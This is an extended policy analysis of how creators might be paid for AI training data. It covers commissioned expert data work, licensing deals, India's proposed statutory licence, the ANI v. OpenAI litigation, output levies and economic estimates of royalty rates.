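The settlement pays only for existing books, so it does almost nothing directly to encourage new ones. Its rules most clearly encourage prompt copyright registration, because authors whose publishers forgot to register promptly got nothing from the fund. Macmillan has offered to compensate its own authors who missed out for this reason.

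### Work made to order

When a developer commissions data, it buys work that does not yet exist. A company whose model drafts poor contracts, for example, can hire lawyers to write good ones, grade the model's attempts, or list what a good contract must contain. Such checklists have become important because models now learn partly by trial and error, which requires a way to score each attempt. A computer can test whether a piece of code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write detailed criteria for judging them. Developers also buy *training environments*, simulated software in which a model attempts a task and receives a score.

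Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits these professionals, offers the best view of the market's size. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, relays figures that the American news site The Information took from a financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and 91% of it came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million over those six months. Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and at that rate contractors would receive about $1.3 billion a year. The book settlement leaves rights holders roughly the same amount after fees and costs, but only once. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, so the whole market probably runs to several billion dollars a year. Investors valued Mercor at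 $20 billion in November 2026, according to its chief executive (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers and $170 in another specialism, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. Dividing the contractors' pay among that many people gives around $500 a week each. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that much of the work is part-time or paid far below the lawyers' rate.

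The same article follows a writer it calls Katya, a former freelance journalist who lost her marketing work to AI. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up, and an AI system interviewed her. She then joined several hundred people who were writing questions a chatbot's users might ask, ideal answers, and lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours. Nobody told her which company's model the work was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

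Commissioning is a surer way to increase the supply of new work than paying for an archive, because the developer pays only when somebody does the work and chooses work that its model lacks. At $45 an hour, $3,000 buys about 67 hours of new writing, whereas paying the same sum for a book from 2009 may not lead to any. The developer also does not have to search for owners, because each worker signs a contract and supplies payment details before starting.

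Commissioned work does not replace the income that authors and reporters earn from readers. Katya's answers go into one company's private dataset and add nothing to the stock of published work. Developers also commission work that will improve a product soon, so they have much more reason to pay a doctor to grade medical advice than to pay a reporter to spend six months investigating a corrupt council. The experts they hire learned their skills at hospitals, law firms and newspapers, which paid for the training. If AI shrinks those employers, there may be fewer experts to hire.

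Workers in this market have little bargaining power. Mercor's revenue comes overwhelmingly from a few buyers, and Katya's experience shows how abruptly one of them can end a project. The high rates paid to scarce specialists may reflect competition between the laboratories, so bargaining power is probably weakest among generalists, whom recruiters can replace easily. Demand may also change, as some researchers expect training environments to take over part of the grading that people do now, although people still have to design the environments. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments, in July 2026.

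### Who gets nothing

Finding copyright owners is expensive mainly when works are scattered among many owners. Microsoft told the Lords committee that strong models train on the equivalent of tens of billions of news articles, and that nobody actively manages most copyrighted material. Copyright arises automatically, so no complete register exists. If tracing and paying the owner of each work cost $31, as it did for books, ten billion works would cost more than $300 billion, which exceeds the UK government's figure for all AI investment worldwide in 2024. Better software would greatly reduce the cost, but a web page is worth far less to a developer than a book, so even 50 cents per page might be too much.

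Owners of small catalogues lose out for a similar reason. A contract with one photographer takes lawyers nearly as long as a contract with Shutterstock and brings in a tiny fraction of the pictures. The trade association techUK told the committee that developers often overlook smaller collections, and that separate negotiations between large companies do not scale. In a DACS survey, 84% of artists said they would license their work for AI training if they were paid, so reluctance to sell is not the main obstacle. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, called the big news deals outliers. Publishers who budget around News Corp's terms are probably making a mistake.

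Other contributors lack a right to sell, or have already given it away. Reddit's users wrote its posts, but Reddit controls access to them and signs the contracts. Film directors and actors often assign all their exclusive rights to the producer, and their representatives told the Lords that they were therefore unlikely to benefit directly from a licence signed by the producer. British law gives performers no clear basis for licensing a clone of their voice. Book authors are better placed when their contracts don't mention AI. The Society of Authors argues that these authors still own the training rights and that publishers are entitled to something like an agent's commission. The Society also reported cases in which authors' work was included in AI deals and the authors did not learn who had used it. The UK government found about 14 major deals with British-owned sellers in 2024 but often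 could not tell whether freelancers would receive anything.

### Whether a voluntary market is enough

The UK government expects licensing to keep growing without new legislation, and OpenAI told the Lords that agreements will "expand as consumer use of AI products grows". The evidence since then mostly supports both. Deals have multiplied, Anthropic has started paying for news, and commissioned data has grown faster than the licensing figures would have suggested. It is also not a market failure when a developer declines to pay for a page that only repeats what others contain.

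That defence holds for individual pages but not for a large body of work. A single answer on a programming forum matters so little to a model that no developer has a reason to bargain with its author. A million such answers may matter a great deal, but a market of separate deals will still pay their authors nothing. The main way they can earn anything is to let a platform charge for access to the collection, but this takes it away from the public, and the money usually goes to the platform.

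Small developers often cannot meet the terms that large content companies ask for, and some small rights holders have turned start-ups away in the hope of a deal with a bigger laboratory. Collective licences from management societies might help both sides, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency plans one for AI training.

Future court rulings could make the market much larger, especially in the United States. If American judges decided that training generally needs permission, developers could no longer use the open web for free, and owners of valuable public websites could sell them licences. But finding billions of scattered owners would still be expensive, so developers would more likely drop most of those owners' works from their training data, or keep copying in a country that allows it, than pay each owner a few cents.

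## Statutory licensing: permission by law in exchange for a fixed payment

A statutory licence would spare developers from negotiating separately with each owner, which is too expensive when the owners are small and scattered. Someone would still have to find the owners to pay them, but training would not have to wait for the search, and owners who want the money would have a reason to come forward.

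Many countries already have such licences for music. In India, radio and television stations may broadcast songs without asking the owners, as long as they pay the official rate. For AI training, the licence would have to cover nearly everything people write, draw, record or film, and no major country has yet adopted a licence that broad.

### India's proposal

The most detailed plan is *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper by a committee appointed in April 2025 by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees the country's Copyright Office. Most of the technology companies that the committee consulted wanted a broad text-and-data-mining exception, and everyone it heard from the content industry wanted voluntary licensing, but the majority of the committee recommended neither.

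Under the plan, any AI developer may train on any copyrighted work to which it has lawful access, without further permission. It may not break through technical protections, and it must pay to get past a paywall. Arul George Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, points out that this leaves unclear whether an ordinary subscription is enough. Someone with a personal subscription to a database of law articles has lawful access to them, but the terms may allow only personal reading, and the publisher may sell a separate, much more expensive licence for AI training. If the subscription is enough, publishers lose the training fees they now negotiate. If the publisher's terms prevail, owners with paywalls can keep setting their own prices, and the statutory price applies mainly to the open web.

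Developers pay nothing while they train a model. Once the product earns money, they owe a fixed percentage of its gross worldwide revenue each year. At an illustrative rate of 1%, a company with sales of $50 million would owe $500,000, even if it lost $200 million that year. India's technology ministry, which supports the plan, asked for a minimum revenue below which nothing is due. The committee's majority thought this unnecessary, since a start-up with little revenue would owe little.

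The percentage falls if the developer trained partly on proprietary data. With a 1% rate and 40% proprietary data, it would pay 0.6%. The committee leaves the formula to the people who set the rate. If they count text from the developer's own models as proprietary, the developer can pay less by generating more of it for training.

Developers who trained models before the law changed would also owe royalties if those models earn money. The committee wants new companies to compete on equal terms with incumbents who took their data for free. But the rule about lawful access would apply only to future training. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at Jindal Global Law School, warns that a developer who trained on pirated books could therefore end up with a valid licence for them. The committee would leave past conduct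 to the courts, but the centre doubts that judges could find infringement once Parliament had licensed the use retroactively.

A government committee of senior officials, lawyers, economists and technical experts would set the rate and review it every three years. Developers and the body that collects the money would each have one representative on the committee, and anyone affected could challenge the rate in court. The rate would be a single flat one, because DPIIT's committee found no reliable way to measure what a particular work adds to a model. It doesn't suggest a percentage, but it cites an Indian radio case in which FM stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue.

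A new non-profit organisation, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money. Its members would be societies of rights holders, one for each class of work, such as music or film. Each developer would file a form stating what kinds of work it used, where they came from and whether they were, for example, news or fiction, without listing titles. CRCAT would use these forms to divide the money among the classes. The committee does not say whether to measure each class by number of works, file size or something else. If file size is used, a two-hour film can count for more than several thousand novels.

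Each society would then pay owners who had registered their works with it, including non-members. A work would earn a share only from models trained after it became available. If a developer adapted a model using news alone, the royalty for that adaptation would go only to works registered as news. India currently has four registered copyright societies, for sound recordings, films, songs and screenwriting, so none covers novels, journalism or photographs. If a class of works had no society, CRCAT would hold its money for three years. If nobody had formed a society by then, the money would go into a welfare fund for creators in that field.

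Owners could not refuse, so they could keep a work out of training only by keeping it offline or behind a barrier that developers could not lawfully pass. In *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, Ambika Aggarwal (2026) asks what would happen to robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell crawlers to stay away from its pages. If developers had a right to use open pages, they could presumably ignore it. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation expects some owners to lock up work that the public can now read free. It argues that developers would lose less data if owners could opt out of the statutory licence than they do under the European opt-out, presumably because owners who stayed in would earn royalties.

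### Nasscom's dissent and other criticism

Nasscom, India's software industry association, had members on the committee and formally dissented. *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan* (Sharma, 2025) reports that the association objected on technical, economic and enforcement grounds. Nasscom wants an exception that covers commercial text and data mining. Owners of freely available pages could opt out with a machine-readable notice, and owners of restricted material through their contracts. Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy institute, also prefers an opt-out for public data, with commercial licences for proprietary data.

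The committee argues that an opt-out mainly protects large companies. Small creators often don't know that they can opt out, and they cannot check whether a developer has obeyed. Other people may also repost a picture without the data that identifies its owner. These are good reasons to doubt an opt-out, but small creators may not know about registration either. A wedding photographer in Nagpur who has never heard of an opt-out has probably never heard of CRCAT. Developers would use the photographs lawfully, and the money would go to creators who had registered.

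Licensing deals rarely reach small owners, a market failure that a statutory licence could correct. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, denies that the market for training data has failed, on the grounds that models learn statistical patterns rather than store works. That argument concerns whether training infringes copyright and doesn't explain why so few deals reach small owners.

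Scaria expects the plan to benefit mainly big music labels and publishers, and criticises the committee for presenting no evidence that AI reduces the number of new works. The committee does cite research showing a 30% fall in writing jobs after ChatGPT's launch and a 17% fall in image-creation jobs after image generators appeared. But those figures measure demand for commissioned work, which could fall without reducing the number of new works. The falls in uploads to Unsplash and DeviantArt are closer to the evidence Scaria asks for, but they don't show that a royalty would reverse the decline.

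### ANI v. OpenAI

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its articles. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused an injunction while the case continues. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the order as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright.

Bansal found provisionally that OpenAI's training was *fair dealing*. Indian law permits fair dealing only for certain purposes, one of which is private or personal use, including research. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources. The judge also thought an injunction would hurt Indian developers and the millions of people in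 India who use ChatGPT, many of them free of charge. The finding rests on the facts of ANI's case and does not mean that training never needs a licence. ANI has appealed on the ground that India has fair dealing and not the broader American fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

The order strengthens an objection that critics had already made to the working paper. Scaria argues that a radio station infringes copyright if it plays a song without permission, so a statutory licence gives the station something in return for its money. But if training is already lawful, a developer would pay for a permission it doesn't need. IPRMENTLAW's *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper* likewise criticises the committee for designing a remedy without first establishing a wrong.

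But a legislature can attach a payment to a lawful use. Many European countries allow people to copy music for private use and require manufacturers of recording devices to pay compensation. Scaria accepts that the government could tax AI developers and says it should call the charge a tax. The name would affect who receives the money, because copyright royalties go to copyright owners, while a government can spend a tax on anyone, including people who contributed to a forum and hold no valuable copyright. In *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025), the think tank Open Future considers the restriction to rights holders the plan's fundamental shortcoming.

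Bansal's economic point is also weaker against the committee's plan than against ANI's claim. A developer cannot negotiate thousands of licences, but a single annual payment with nothing due in advance is much easier to manage, though whether the developer can afford it depends on the rate.

The proposal has made little visible progress. The committee promised a second paper, on who owns what AI produces, within two months of the first. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the committee had still not prepared it.

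### Training abroad

Indian copyright law applies only in India, and the copying involved in training happens on the developer's servers, which can be anywhere. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation therefore argues that a developer could train a model in another country, owe nothing under the licence, and still sell its product to Indians. India might lose data centres and engineering jobs and collect very little.

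In the ANI case, Bansal held that Indian law did apply, because OpenAI had accessed the articles from India. OpenAI challenged that finding on 21 November 2026, arguing that merely accessing content does not breach copyright and that the training took place entirely outside India, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). ANI replies that the training begins when OpenAI takes articles from ANI's website in India. The court listed the appeal for 5 December.

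Even if ANI wins, the place of access is an awkward basis for a national licence. Many developers train on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that an American non-profit compiles. A developer that downloads the archive in Virginia never accesses an Indian website, although the archive contains Indian newspapers. Courts would have to decide whether Common Crawl's access counts as the developer's.

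Parliament could avoid the problem by basing the charge on sales in India, wherever the training happened. A company with paying customers in a country usually has contracts and tax records there, and moving its servers would not reduce the bill. DPIIT's committee proposes to charge on worldwide revenue instead. If India took 1% of a developer's worldwide revenue and ninety-nine other countries did the same, the developer would owe everything it earned. Charges on sales within each country would not overlap in this way. They would still miss models that people download free from abroad and run on their own computers.

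### Charging for outputs instead of training

In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), Martin Senftleben, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, proposes a levy on what AI systems produce rather than on their training. He argues that these systems can now replace human writers, musicians and artists in the market, and that the companies selling them should pay for this. Collective management societies would receive the money and use it to support human authors and new human work. Providers would owe the levy for offering their systems in Europe, so they could not avoid it by training elsewhere.

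A charge on outputs also matches the harm better than a royalty on training. An illustrator who never put a picture online can lose commissions to an image generator as easily as one whose portfolio is in the training data. A training royalty pays only the second illustrator, though both have less reason to keep drawing. The evidence from Pixiv and the freelance platforms, where competition from AI explains much of the decline, supports Senftleben's choice to charge for outputs.

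The main weakness of charging for AI output is that much of it replaces nothing an author would have sold. People use the same chatbot to write a sonnet, correct a spreadsheet formula and draft an apology to a landlord. Charging for all three would put a fee on ordinary work to compensate poets, while charging only for the sonnet would require someone to classify billions of answers. A fixed share of each provider's revenue could serve as a rough substitute, though it would be somewhat unfair to providers whose customers mostly write code.

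The two charges also treat licensed data differently. India's plan would reduce the royalty for developers that use proprietary data, so one that licensed everything it used would owe little or nothing. This gives developers some reason to sign deals with owners. Senftleben's levy would apply to that developer as well as to one that scraped the web, unless the law let developers deduct what they had already paid for licences.

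A study for the European Parliament, as DPIIT's committee describes it, recommends a statutory right to payment for AI training that creators cannot sign away, collected through collective management societies. The amount would depend on the scale of use, the nature of the works and the commercial value of the model. This would help freelancers and film directors whose contracts give all their rights to a publisher or producer. India's plan would entitle performers, and authors whose works are used in films and recordings, to a share of the payments, but it is less specific about reporters whose newspapers own the copyright.

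### The American licence for songs

The United States has had a statutory licence for recorded songs, called the *mechanical licence*, since 1909. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had held that a piano roll, the perforated paper that works a player piano, was not a copy of the song on it. Congress responded by giving songwriters control over mechanical reproduction, which came to include records. But one manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, had been signing exclusive contracts with music publishers, and Congress feared a monopoly. So it let anyone record a song for 2 cents a copy once the owner had allowed one recording.

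The rate stayed at 2 cents from 1909 until 1978. Prices rose roughly sevenfold in that time, so by the end the payment was worth less than a third of a cent in 1909 money. Congress had written the figure into the statute, and record companies had good reason to oppose a change. Specialist bodies now set the rate, but it still changes slowly. It stood at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022 and rose to 12 cents in 2023, with annual adjustments for inflation.

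A percentage of revenue, as in India's plan, keeps up with inflation automatically but leads to different disputes. Streaming services, for example, pay songwriters a share of revenue under the same licence, at rates set by three officials called Copyright Royalty Judges. In 2020 an appeals court sent the rates for 2018 to 2022 back to the judges, who didn't settle the final figures until 2023, after the period had ended. In 2024 Spotify began treating its Premium subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which reduced the revenue on which it paid these royalties, and the collective that gathers them sued.

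AI companies could do the same far more easily. Google puts AI summaries in a search engine funded by advertising, and Microsoft sells AI features together with word processors and spreadsheets. Someone would have to decide how much of an office suite's price counts as AI revenue, and each company would benefit from a low figure. A rate-setting committee needs a rule for bundles from the start, because companies will set their prices to take advantage of any gaps.

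The official rate for songs has also worked as a ceiling. Record companies may negotiate directly with publishers, but they have no need to offer more than this because the law already grants them permission at that price. For decades, they commonly insisted on paying singers who wrote their own songs only three quarters of the official rate. A statutory licence for training would probably limit voluntary deals in the same way. News publishers could still charge for fast delivery, clean files or access to a private archive, but few buyers would pay more than the official rate for the right to train.

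The money goes to songwriters and their publishers if they can be found. In 2021 a single collective took over the licence for streaming and downloads in the United States, and the streaming services gave it about $424 million in past royalties that they had failed to match with owners. Photographs and blog posts would probably be harder to match than songs, which have identifying codes.

### Levies on private copying

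In 1965 West Germany legalised taping music at home for private use and made the manufacturers of tape recorders pay for it. Many European countries followed, and since 2001 EU law has required countries that permit private copying to give rights holders fair compensation. Manufacturers and importers usually pay a fixed sum for each device or blank disc and pass it on in the price. Collective management societies divide the money using surveys, sales figures and broadcasting data, since nobody knows what each household copied. Europe has therefore paid creators for decades without tracing individual uses, which is the main reason for thinking that a similar payment for AI training could work.

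The levies have had trouble keeping up with technology. German societies and phone makers agreed on an amount for smartphones only at the end of 2015, eight years after the first iPhone, and applied it to phones already sold. In the United States, a 1992 law put a 2% charge on digital audio recorders but left out general-purpose computers, and in 1999 an appeals court ruled that an early MP3 player fell outside it too. People moved their music to devices without a levy, and the charge never brought in much. An AI law that covered only chatbots or large language models could become obsolete just as fast.

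Levies also fall on people who copy nothing. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may not charge the levy on equipment clearly intended for professional use, such as discs that a hospital buys for its X-rays. Companies that use a model to sort invoices would object to a levy on AI outputs for the same reason.

The levies offer a useful precedent for dealing with foreign sellers. A German company, Opus, sold blank discs online to Dutch customers without paying the Dutch levy. The Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that the Netherlands had to ensure that rights holders were compensated, even though the seller was abroad. The copying, and so the harm, happened where the customers lived. That reasoning fits Senftleben's levy well, because the harm is lost sales, which also occur where the customers are.

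Authors, performers and producers share the proceeds, and several countries set part aside for social and cultural funds. Austria set aside half, which the Court of Justice accepted in principle in 2013. Even a long-established society can pay the wrong people. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that VG Wort, the writers' society, had no right to give publishers a fixed share, which had been as high as half for some kinds of work.

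| Scheme | What is charged | Who receives the money | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's proposal | Worldwide revenue from a model trained on copyrighted works | Owners of registered works | No |
| Senftleben's levy | Provision of AI systems whose output can replace human work | Societies, to support authors and new work | The levy does not decide this |
| US mechanical licence | Copies of a recorded song, or streaming revenue | Songwriters and publishers | Only before the first release |
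| Private copying levies | Recording devices and blank media | Authors, performers, producers and cultural funds | No |

### Loss of consent

India's plan offers nothing to an author who objects to AI training at any price. Aggarwal compares it with a Spanish draft decree that would have let collective management societies license non-members' works for training, with a right to opt out and a three-year limit. The Spanish plan was gentler than India's but still failed after a severe backlash. In an informal survey in Spain, authors said they would rather keep their works from AI developers than be paid for them.

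An informal survey during a public row tends to attract the angriest people. Other evidence suggests that objectors are a minority, at least where the money is good. Most artists in the DACS survey were willing to license their work, and very few owners withdrew from the Anthropic settlement. If most creators would accept payment, developers would lose little from a right to refuse, so there is little reason to deny it. The main risk is that large companies could withdraw whole catalogues to get a better price. A law could let individual authors refuse but hold companies to the licence, since only people have objections of conscience.

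By contrast, a smaller group of authors wants their work to be reused free. They publish under Creative Commons licences, which allow this on certain conditions. Aggarwal notes that compulsory payment conflicts with that choice. Under India's plan, a developer would still pay for their works, and if these authors did not register, the money would go to authors who did.

### International copyright treaties

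Nearly every country belongs to the Berne Convention, which gives authors the exclusive right to authorise copies of their works. The treaty expressly allows compulsory licences for recording music and for broadcasting, but has no such clause for computer analysis or AI. A licence for training would have to rely on the general rule for exceptions, known as the *three-step test*. Under this test, a country may permit copying only in certain special cases, and the copying must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property includes a similar test, which governments can enforce against one another.

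Payment helps meet the final requirement. The records of the 1967 conference that adopted the test give the example of companies making many photocopies, which may be acceptable if the law provides fair payment. A paid licence is therefore easier to defend than a free exception. But a licence covering every work in existence is harder to describe as a special case. And each time a publisher sells training rights, such sales look more like normal exploitation, which a compulsory licence would undercut.

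The registration requirement may also conflict with the Berne Convention, which forbids countries to make the enjoyment or exercise of copyright depend on formalities. Owners who had not registered with an Indian society would receive nothing. India could argue that they keep their rights and only have to tell the payer who they are, as members of any collecting society do. This argument would be more convincing if foreign authors could register easily and unclaimed money were held for them for some years.

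The treaties limit governments less in practice than on paper. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that allow commercial training without payment, and neither has faced a case at the World Trade Organization over them. In 2000 a WTO panel found that the United States had broken the rules by letting many bars and shops play broadcast music free. The United States paid about $3.3 million in compensation and kept its law. A smaller country might have more to fear from a trade dispute. If training does not involve infringement, as Bansal provisionally found, the three-step test hardly matters, because a country needs an exception only where an exclusive right applies.

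### Rates set by lobbying

Once the state sets the price, rights holders and developers will spend money trying to influence it. Aggarwal expects well-organised media industries to win the best terms and disappointed parties to go to court. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation complains that owners and developers have too few seats on the committee, but giving them more would worsen the problem Aggarwal describes. It would also leave the people who use AI unrepresented, though they would bear part of the cost.

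DPIIT's committee points out that Indian ministries already set railway fares, grain prices and fertiliser subsidies. But there the government sells the service or pays the subsidy, so a badly set figure affects its own budget. A wrong royalty rate moves money between private parties, and the government loses nothing directly. The US Copyright Office prefers voluntary collective licensing partly because, it warns, rates fixed under a compulsory licence are difficult to undo.

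The history of the mechanical licence suggests that delay does more damage than an unfair first decision. Record companies only had to prevent a vote, without winning the argument about the right price for a song, and inflation reduced the value of the 2 cents. India's review every three years is a safeguard only if the reviews finish on time, and the committee concedes that rate-setting for Indian broadcasting takes years. Developers would gain most from a slow start because they would pay nothing until a rate existed, and a small company might no longer exist when the arrears fell due. Parliament could reduce the reward for delay by putting a provisional rate in the law, payable while the committee and the courts worked, and correcting the payments afterwards.

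## How high a statutory royalty should be

Peukert's December 2025 study for the European Parliament suggests a way for a rate-setting committee to choose a royalty other than splitting the difference between two lobbies. It compares the value of AI to users with the cost of making new work, and recommends a statutory licence at the lowest rate that keeps enough new work coming.

### How the model turns works into a royalty

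The model begins with *A*, the most that any user would pay for AI:

A = θ(σ) × D_S × μ^m

D_S is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The function θ(σ) = σ^2.88 is a discount for missing works, and it equals 1 when developers can use everything. If 2% of works are missing, θ falls to about 0.94, so AI loses about 6% of its value. The loss is larger than 2% because the works that owners withdraw are not a random sample.

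The last term measures freshness:

μ = D_f ÷ (λ × D_S), up to a maximum of 1

D_f is the flow of new works each month, and λ is the share of the stock that goes stale each month, which Peukert puts at 1.5%. In a stock of 1,000 works, 15 go stale each month, so μ stays at 1 if people make 15 new ones and falls to 0.8 if they make only 12. The exponent *m* sets how much a change in μ matters to users. At the study's value of 0.5, a fall in μ from 1 to 0.8 cuts the most anyone would pay by about 11%.

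Developers pay a royalty at rate *r* on their sales, *S*. After a share τ goes on running the scheme, the money left for creators is:

F = (1 − τ) × r × S

The study sets τ at 10%, roughly what European collecting societies spend. It assumes that without payment, AI reduces the flow of new work by 21%, a figure it takes from the Unsplash photographers. The royalty has to cover the cost of producing the missing 21%.

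As the rate rises from zero, each increase at first pays for more of the missing works, so μ climbs towards 1 and AI becomes more useful. Once people make enough new work to replace everything that goes stale, μ cannot rise any further, and a higher rate only raises prices for users and the cost of administration. The best rate for society as a whole is therefore the lowest one that achieves full replacement. Creators would prefer a higher rate and developers would prefer none, although without a royalty the developers' data would go stale and they would eventually suffer too.

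### The results

Peukert estimates users' gains from an experiment by Brynjolfsson and Collis (2025), who offered Americans money to give up AI. The participants' answers imply that AI is worth about $97 billion a year to American users beyond what they pay for it. In the model, total welfare is this gain plus developers' profits and creators' income, minus the cost of making the extra works and running the scheme. The welfare and income figures below are from the study, and the royalty rates are calculated from the payments it reports.

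| Rule | Implied royalty, as a share of sales | Creators' net income from royalties | Total welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the lowest sufficient rate | About half | $3 million | $98.8 billion |
| Opt-in, with equal bargaining power | About 97% | $32.2 billion | $84.6 billion |
| Exception without payment | None | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | None | None | $73.9 billion |
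| Opt-in, with terms that suit creators best | About 99% | $43.0 billion | $63.6 billion |

In the model, creators gain almost nothing from the statutory licence because the roughly $2.2 billion they receive in royalties only covers the cost of making the additional works. Anyone who thinks they deserve a share of AI's profits will be disappointed by a definition of the best policy that leaves creators hardly any richer.

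### A royalty of about half of sales

The study calls its recommended royalty "modest" without giving the percentage, but it can be estimated from the results. Creators receive $2.2 billion and AI firms keep $2.3 billion, so before administration costs the royalty is 2.2 ÷ (2.2 + 2.3), or about 49% of sales. The royalty also has to cover $243 million in administration costs before creators are paid, which raises it to about 52%.

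The technical appendix confirms the figure. The study estimates American AI sales at $2.25 billion by assigning 15% of OpenAI's $12 billion worldwide revenue to the United States and assuming that ChatGPT has 80% of the market. With the appendix's inputs, the model's price formula gives nearly the same split between creators and firms as the published results, at a rate of about half. Users' gain comes out about $3 billion lower, so the published results probably used slightly different inputs.

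A royalty of half of sales would do terrible damage in most industries. It does little in this model because users value AI at about forty times what they pay for it. The price of AI is:

p = (1 − κ) ÷ (1 − κ × r) × A

κ measures competition between developers, from 0 for a monopoly to 1 for perfect competition. The study sets it at 0.988. With no royalty, the price is tiny compared with *A*. A royalty of 50% almost doubles the price, from about $5 to $10, but only about 1% of users leave, because the increase is small next to the $400 that the product is worth to the keenest of them. Users pay nearly the whole royalty, so developers' income after royalties barely changes.

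The same arithmetic weakens the comparison with opt-in. Creators' net income of $32.2 billion, $2.2 billion of production costs and $3.8 billion of administration add up to royalties of about $38 billion, while AI firms keep $1.3 billion. The model therefore predicts that owners with equal bargaining power would take about 97% of sales. At that rate, the price of AI rises more than twentyfold and about a quarter of users give it up.

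No real licensing market looks like this. Meta's deal with News Corp, one of the largest on record, is worth up to $50 million a year, which is trivial next to Meta's revenue. The voluntary market's weakness is that it leaves most owners out. The model barely captures this, because nearly every owner in it opts in once the royalty exceeds a few per cent. So the $14.2 billion advantage that the study reports for a statutory licence over opt-in comes mostly from assuming very expensive private deals. A statutory licence may still be better, but mainly because it would include the owners whom developers now ignore.

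### The same money from today's revenue

AI companies now earn far more than the study assumed. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, and $2.2 billion is about 3.2% of that. With 10% for administration, the rate would be about 3.6%.

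This comparison is rough. Anthropic's revenue is worldwide, while the study's figures are for the United States, and a worldwide royalty would have to support creators worldwide. But OpenAI, Google and others would also pay, which would lower the rate. The new revenue may also mean that AI is now more valuable, and so is keeping its training data fresh. Still, the order of magnitude has clearly changed, and a royalty of half of sales made sense only when sales were tiny.

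A 3% royalty would cost Anthropic about $510 million a quarter. That would have nearly doubled its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, but it is less than the roughly $600 million of revenue the company gave up that quarter through price cuts and discounts. The burden would be substantial but manageable for a company growing this fast. Since developers are competing on price, they would probably pass much of the royalty on to customers, as the model predicts.

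A percentage fixed in law can soon raise far too much money when revenue grows quickly. In the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, an annual rate of $5.6 billion. Raising $2.2 billion from that would have taken a royalty of 39%. A year later, the same royalty would have raised about $27 billion. India's proposed review every three years would come much too late to correct this. It would be better for the committee to decide how much money new work needs, then set the percentage each year to raise that sum from the latest revenue.

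### What each person would get

A royalty of 1 per cent on $68 billion would raise $680 million. If 10 million people claimed equal shares, each would receive $68 a year, or $61 after administrative costs. The 10 million is only an illustration, but it is not unreasonably high. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, describes Europe's creative workforce alone as "numbering in the millions", and many contributors to AI training, such as people who answer questions on forums, do not work in creative jobs.

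| Royalty on $68 billion | Total raised | Equal share for 10 million claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $680 million | $68 |
| 3% | $2.0 billion | $204 |
| 7% | $4.8 billion | $476 |
| 49% | $33.3 billion | $3,332 |

A 1% royalty on Anthropic's revenue would give each of 10 million people $68, and few people would write another book for that. Replacing $7,000 of lost income for each of them would cost $70 billion, which is more than Anthropic's whole revenue. If the royalty covered companies with a combined revenue three times Anthropic's, 1% would still give each person only $204.

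If the same $680 million were divided among only 100,000 working reporters, photographers and writers, each would get $6,800. That would pay for a good deal of new work, but the scheme would have to turn away 99 of every 100 claimants and justify its choice of the rest. A royalty that pays everyone who contributed is therefore quite a different policy from one that encourages new work, even at the same rate.

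### Whether the money becomes new work

In the study, all of the $2.2 billion goes to the missing fifth of works, which nobody would make without it. No payout rule could do that, because nobody can tell which photographs a photographer would have taken anyway. A scheme that paid the same for every new work would spend nearly four dollars on works that people would have made anyway for each dollar it spent on the missing ones. With the appendix's inputs, the full cost of a month-by-month flow of new works that keeps the stock fresh is about $9.9 billion. If every missing work needed its whole cost covered, the scheme would have to pay close to that amount, about 15% of Anthropic's annual revenue instead of 3%. The true figure is probably lower, since many missing works need only a small payment.

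Paying for old works would leave even less money for new ones. In the model, a year's new works equal about 18% of the existing stock, so a fund that paid every work equally would spend only about 15 cents of each dollar on works from the past year. Peukert suggests that a statutory licence could avoid this by applying only to future works. India's plan is not limited to future works.

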